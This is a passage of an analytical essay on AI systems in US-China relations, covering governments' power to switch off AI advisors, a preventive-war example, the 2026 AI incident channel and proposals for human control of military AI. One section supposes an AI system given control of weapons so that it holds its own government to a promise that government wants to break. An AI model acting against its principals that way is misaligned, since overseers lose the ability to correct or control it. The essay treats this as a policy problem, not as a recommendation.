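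### Who can switch it off?

A government can overrule its advisor, replace it or give it new instructions. If A's advisor promises B's advisor that A will not attack, the promise is only as reliable as A's current government and any later one. Even if the advisors trusted each other completely, they could only offer predictions of what their leaders will do.

The example of preventive war shows how much trust B might need to earn. A's power is about to collapse, and it could get 6.5 by fighting at once. Suppose B puts an AI system in charge of a settlement that treats A as if its power had not declined. If A were certain the system would stay in charge, it would value peace at 6.85 and would not attack. If B's next government might switch the system off and impose the worse settlement, A should keep the peace only if it thinks the system has at least a 90 percent chance of surviving. A more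 generous settlement would reduce the confidence A needs, but it would also give B's next government more reason to switch the system off.

B could make the promise firmer by giving up some control. It might put money in a third country's bank and let a jointly inspected system release it to A on schedule. This would work only for things B can hand over in advance, and the third country would have to resist pressure from a much stronger B. To bind itself on war and peace, B would have to let the system control weapons or stop B's own officers from using them. A system that held B to a promise B wanted to break would also no longer be loyal in the sense assumed so far.

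The United States and China are moving in the opposite direction. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule is a sensible protection against malfunctions, but it also leaves people free to break any promise an AI system makes on their behalf.

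### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments took more modest steps in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, the first between their countries since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that a first session took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

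Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

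Such a channel could help with mistakes that only one side can recognise, like the accidents in Payne's games. But a government that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. A message would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, because an attacker would not want to give the victim time to respond. Suppose China would otherwise see a 40 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If the United States would send an early warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, receiving one should lower China's estimate to about 8 percent. A message that the United States would send in every case should not change the estimate. Logs showing how the system failed would also help, though they might reveal how it works.

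Officials said little more about the channel in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. No written statement included the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November there were no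 public reports that the channel was working.

Experts outside government have proposed more specific measures. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and members of both delegations contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson and others. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has sustained the talks. In September 2026 BOL News reported proposals from two participants. Sisson, who is at Brookings, proposed that only humans have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed similar limits and a military hotline, which officials could use to say that an operation was accidental,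 unauthorised or still under investigation.

A hotline helps only if someone answers it, and experts quoted in the same report doubted that the existing military channel would work well in a fast-moving crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a more regular arrangement, modeled on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get some practical benefit.

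Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Without a shared definition, one government could require an officer to study each target while the other let one approve a hundred with a single click, and both could claim to be keeping their promise. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government had formally adopted the broader proposals when BOL News reported them. Even a precise rule would be hard to check, because a rival may be able to see a missile leave its silo but not whether a person or a machine decided to launch it.
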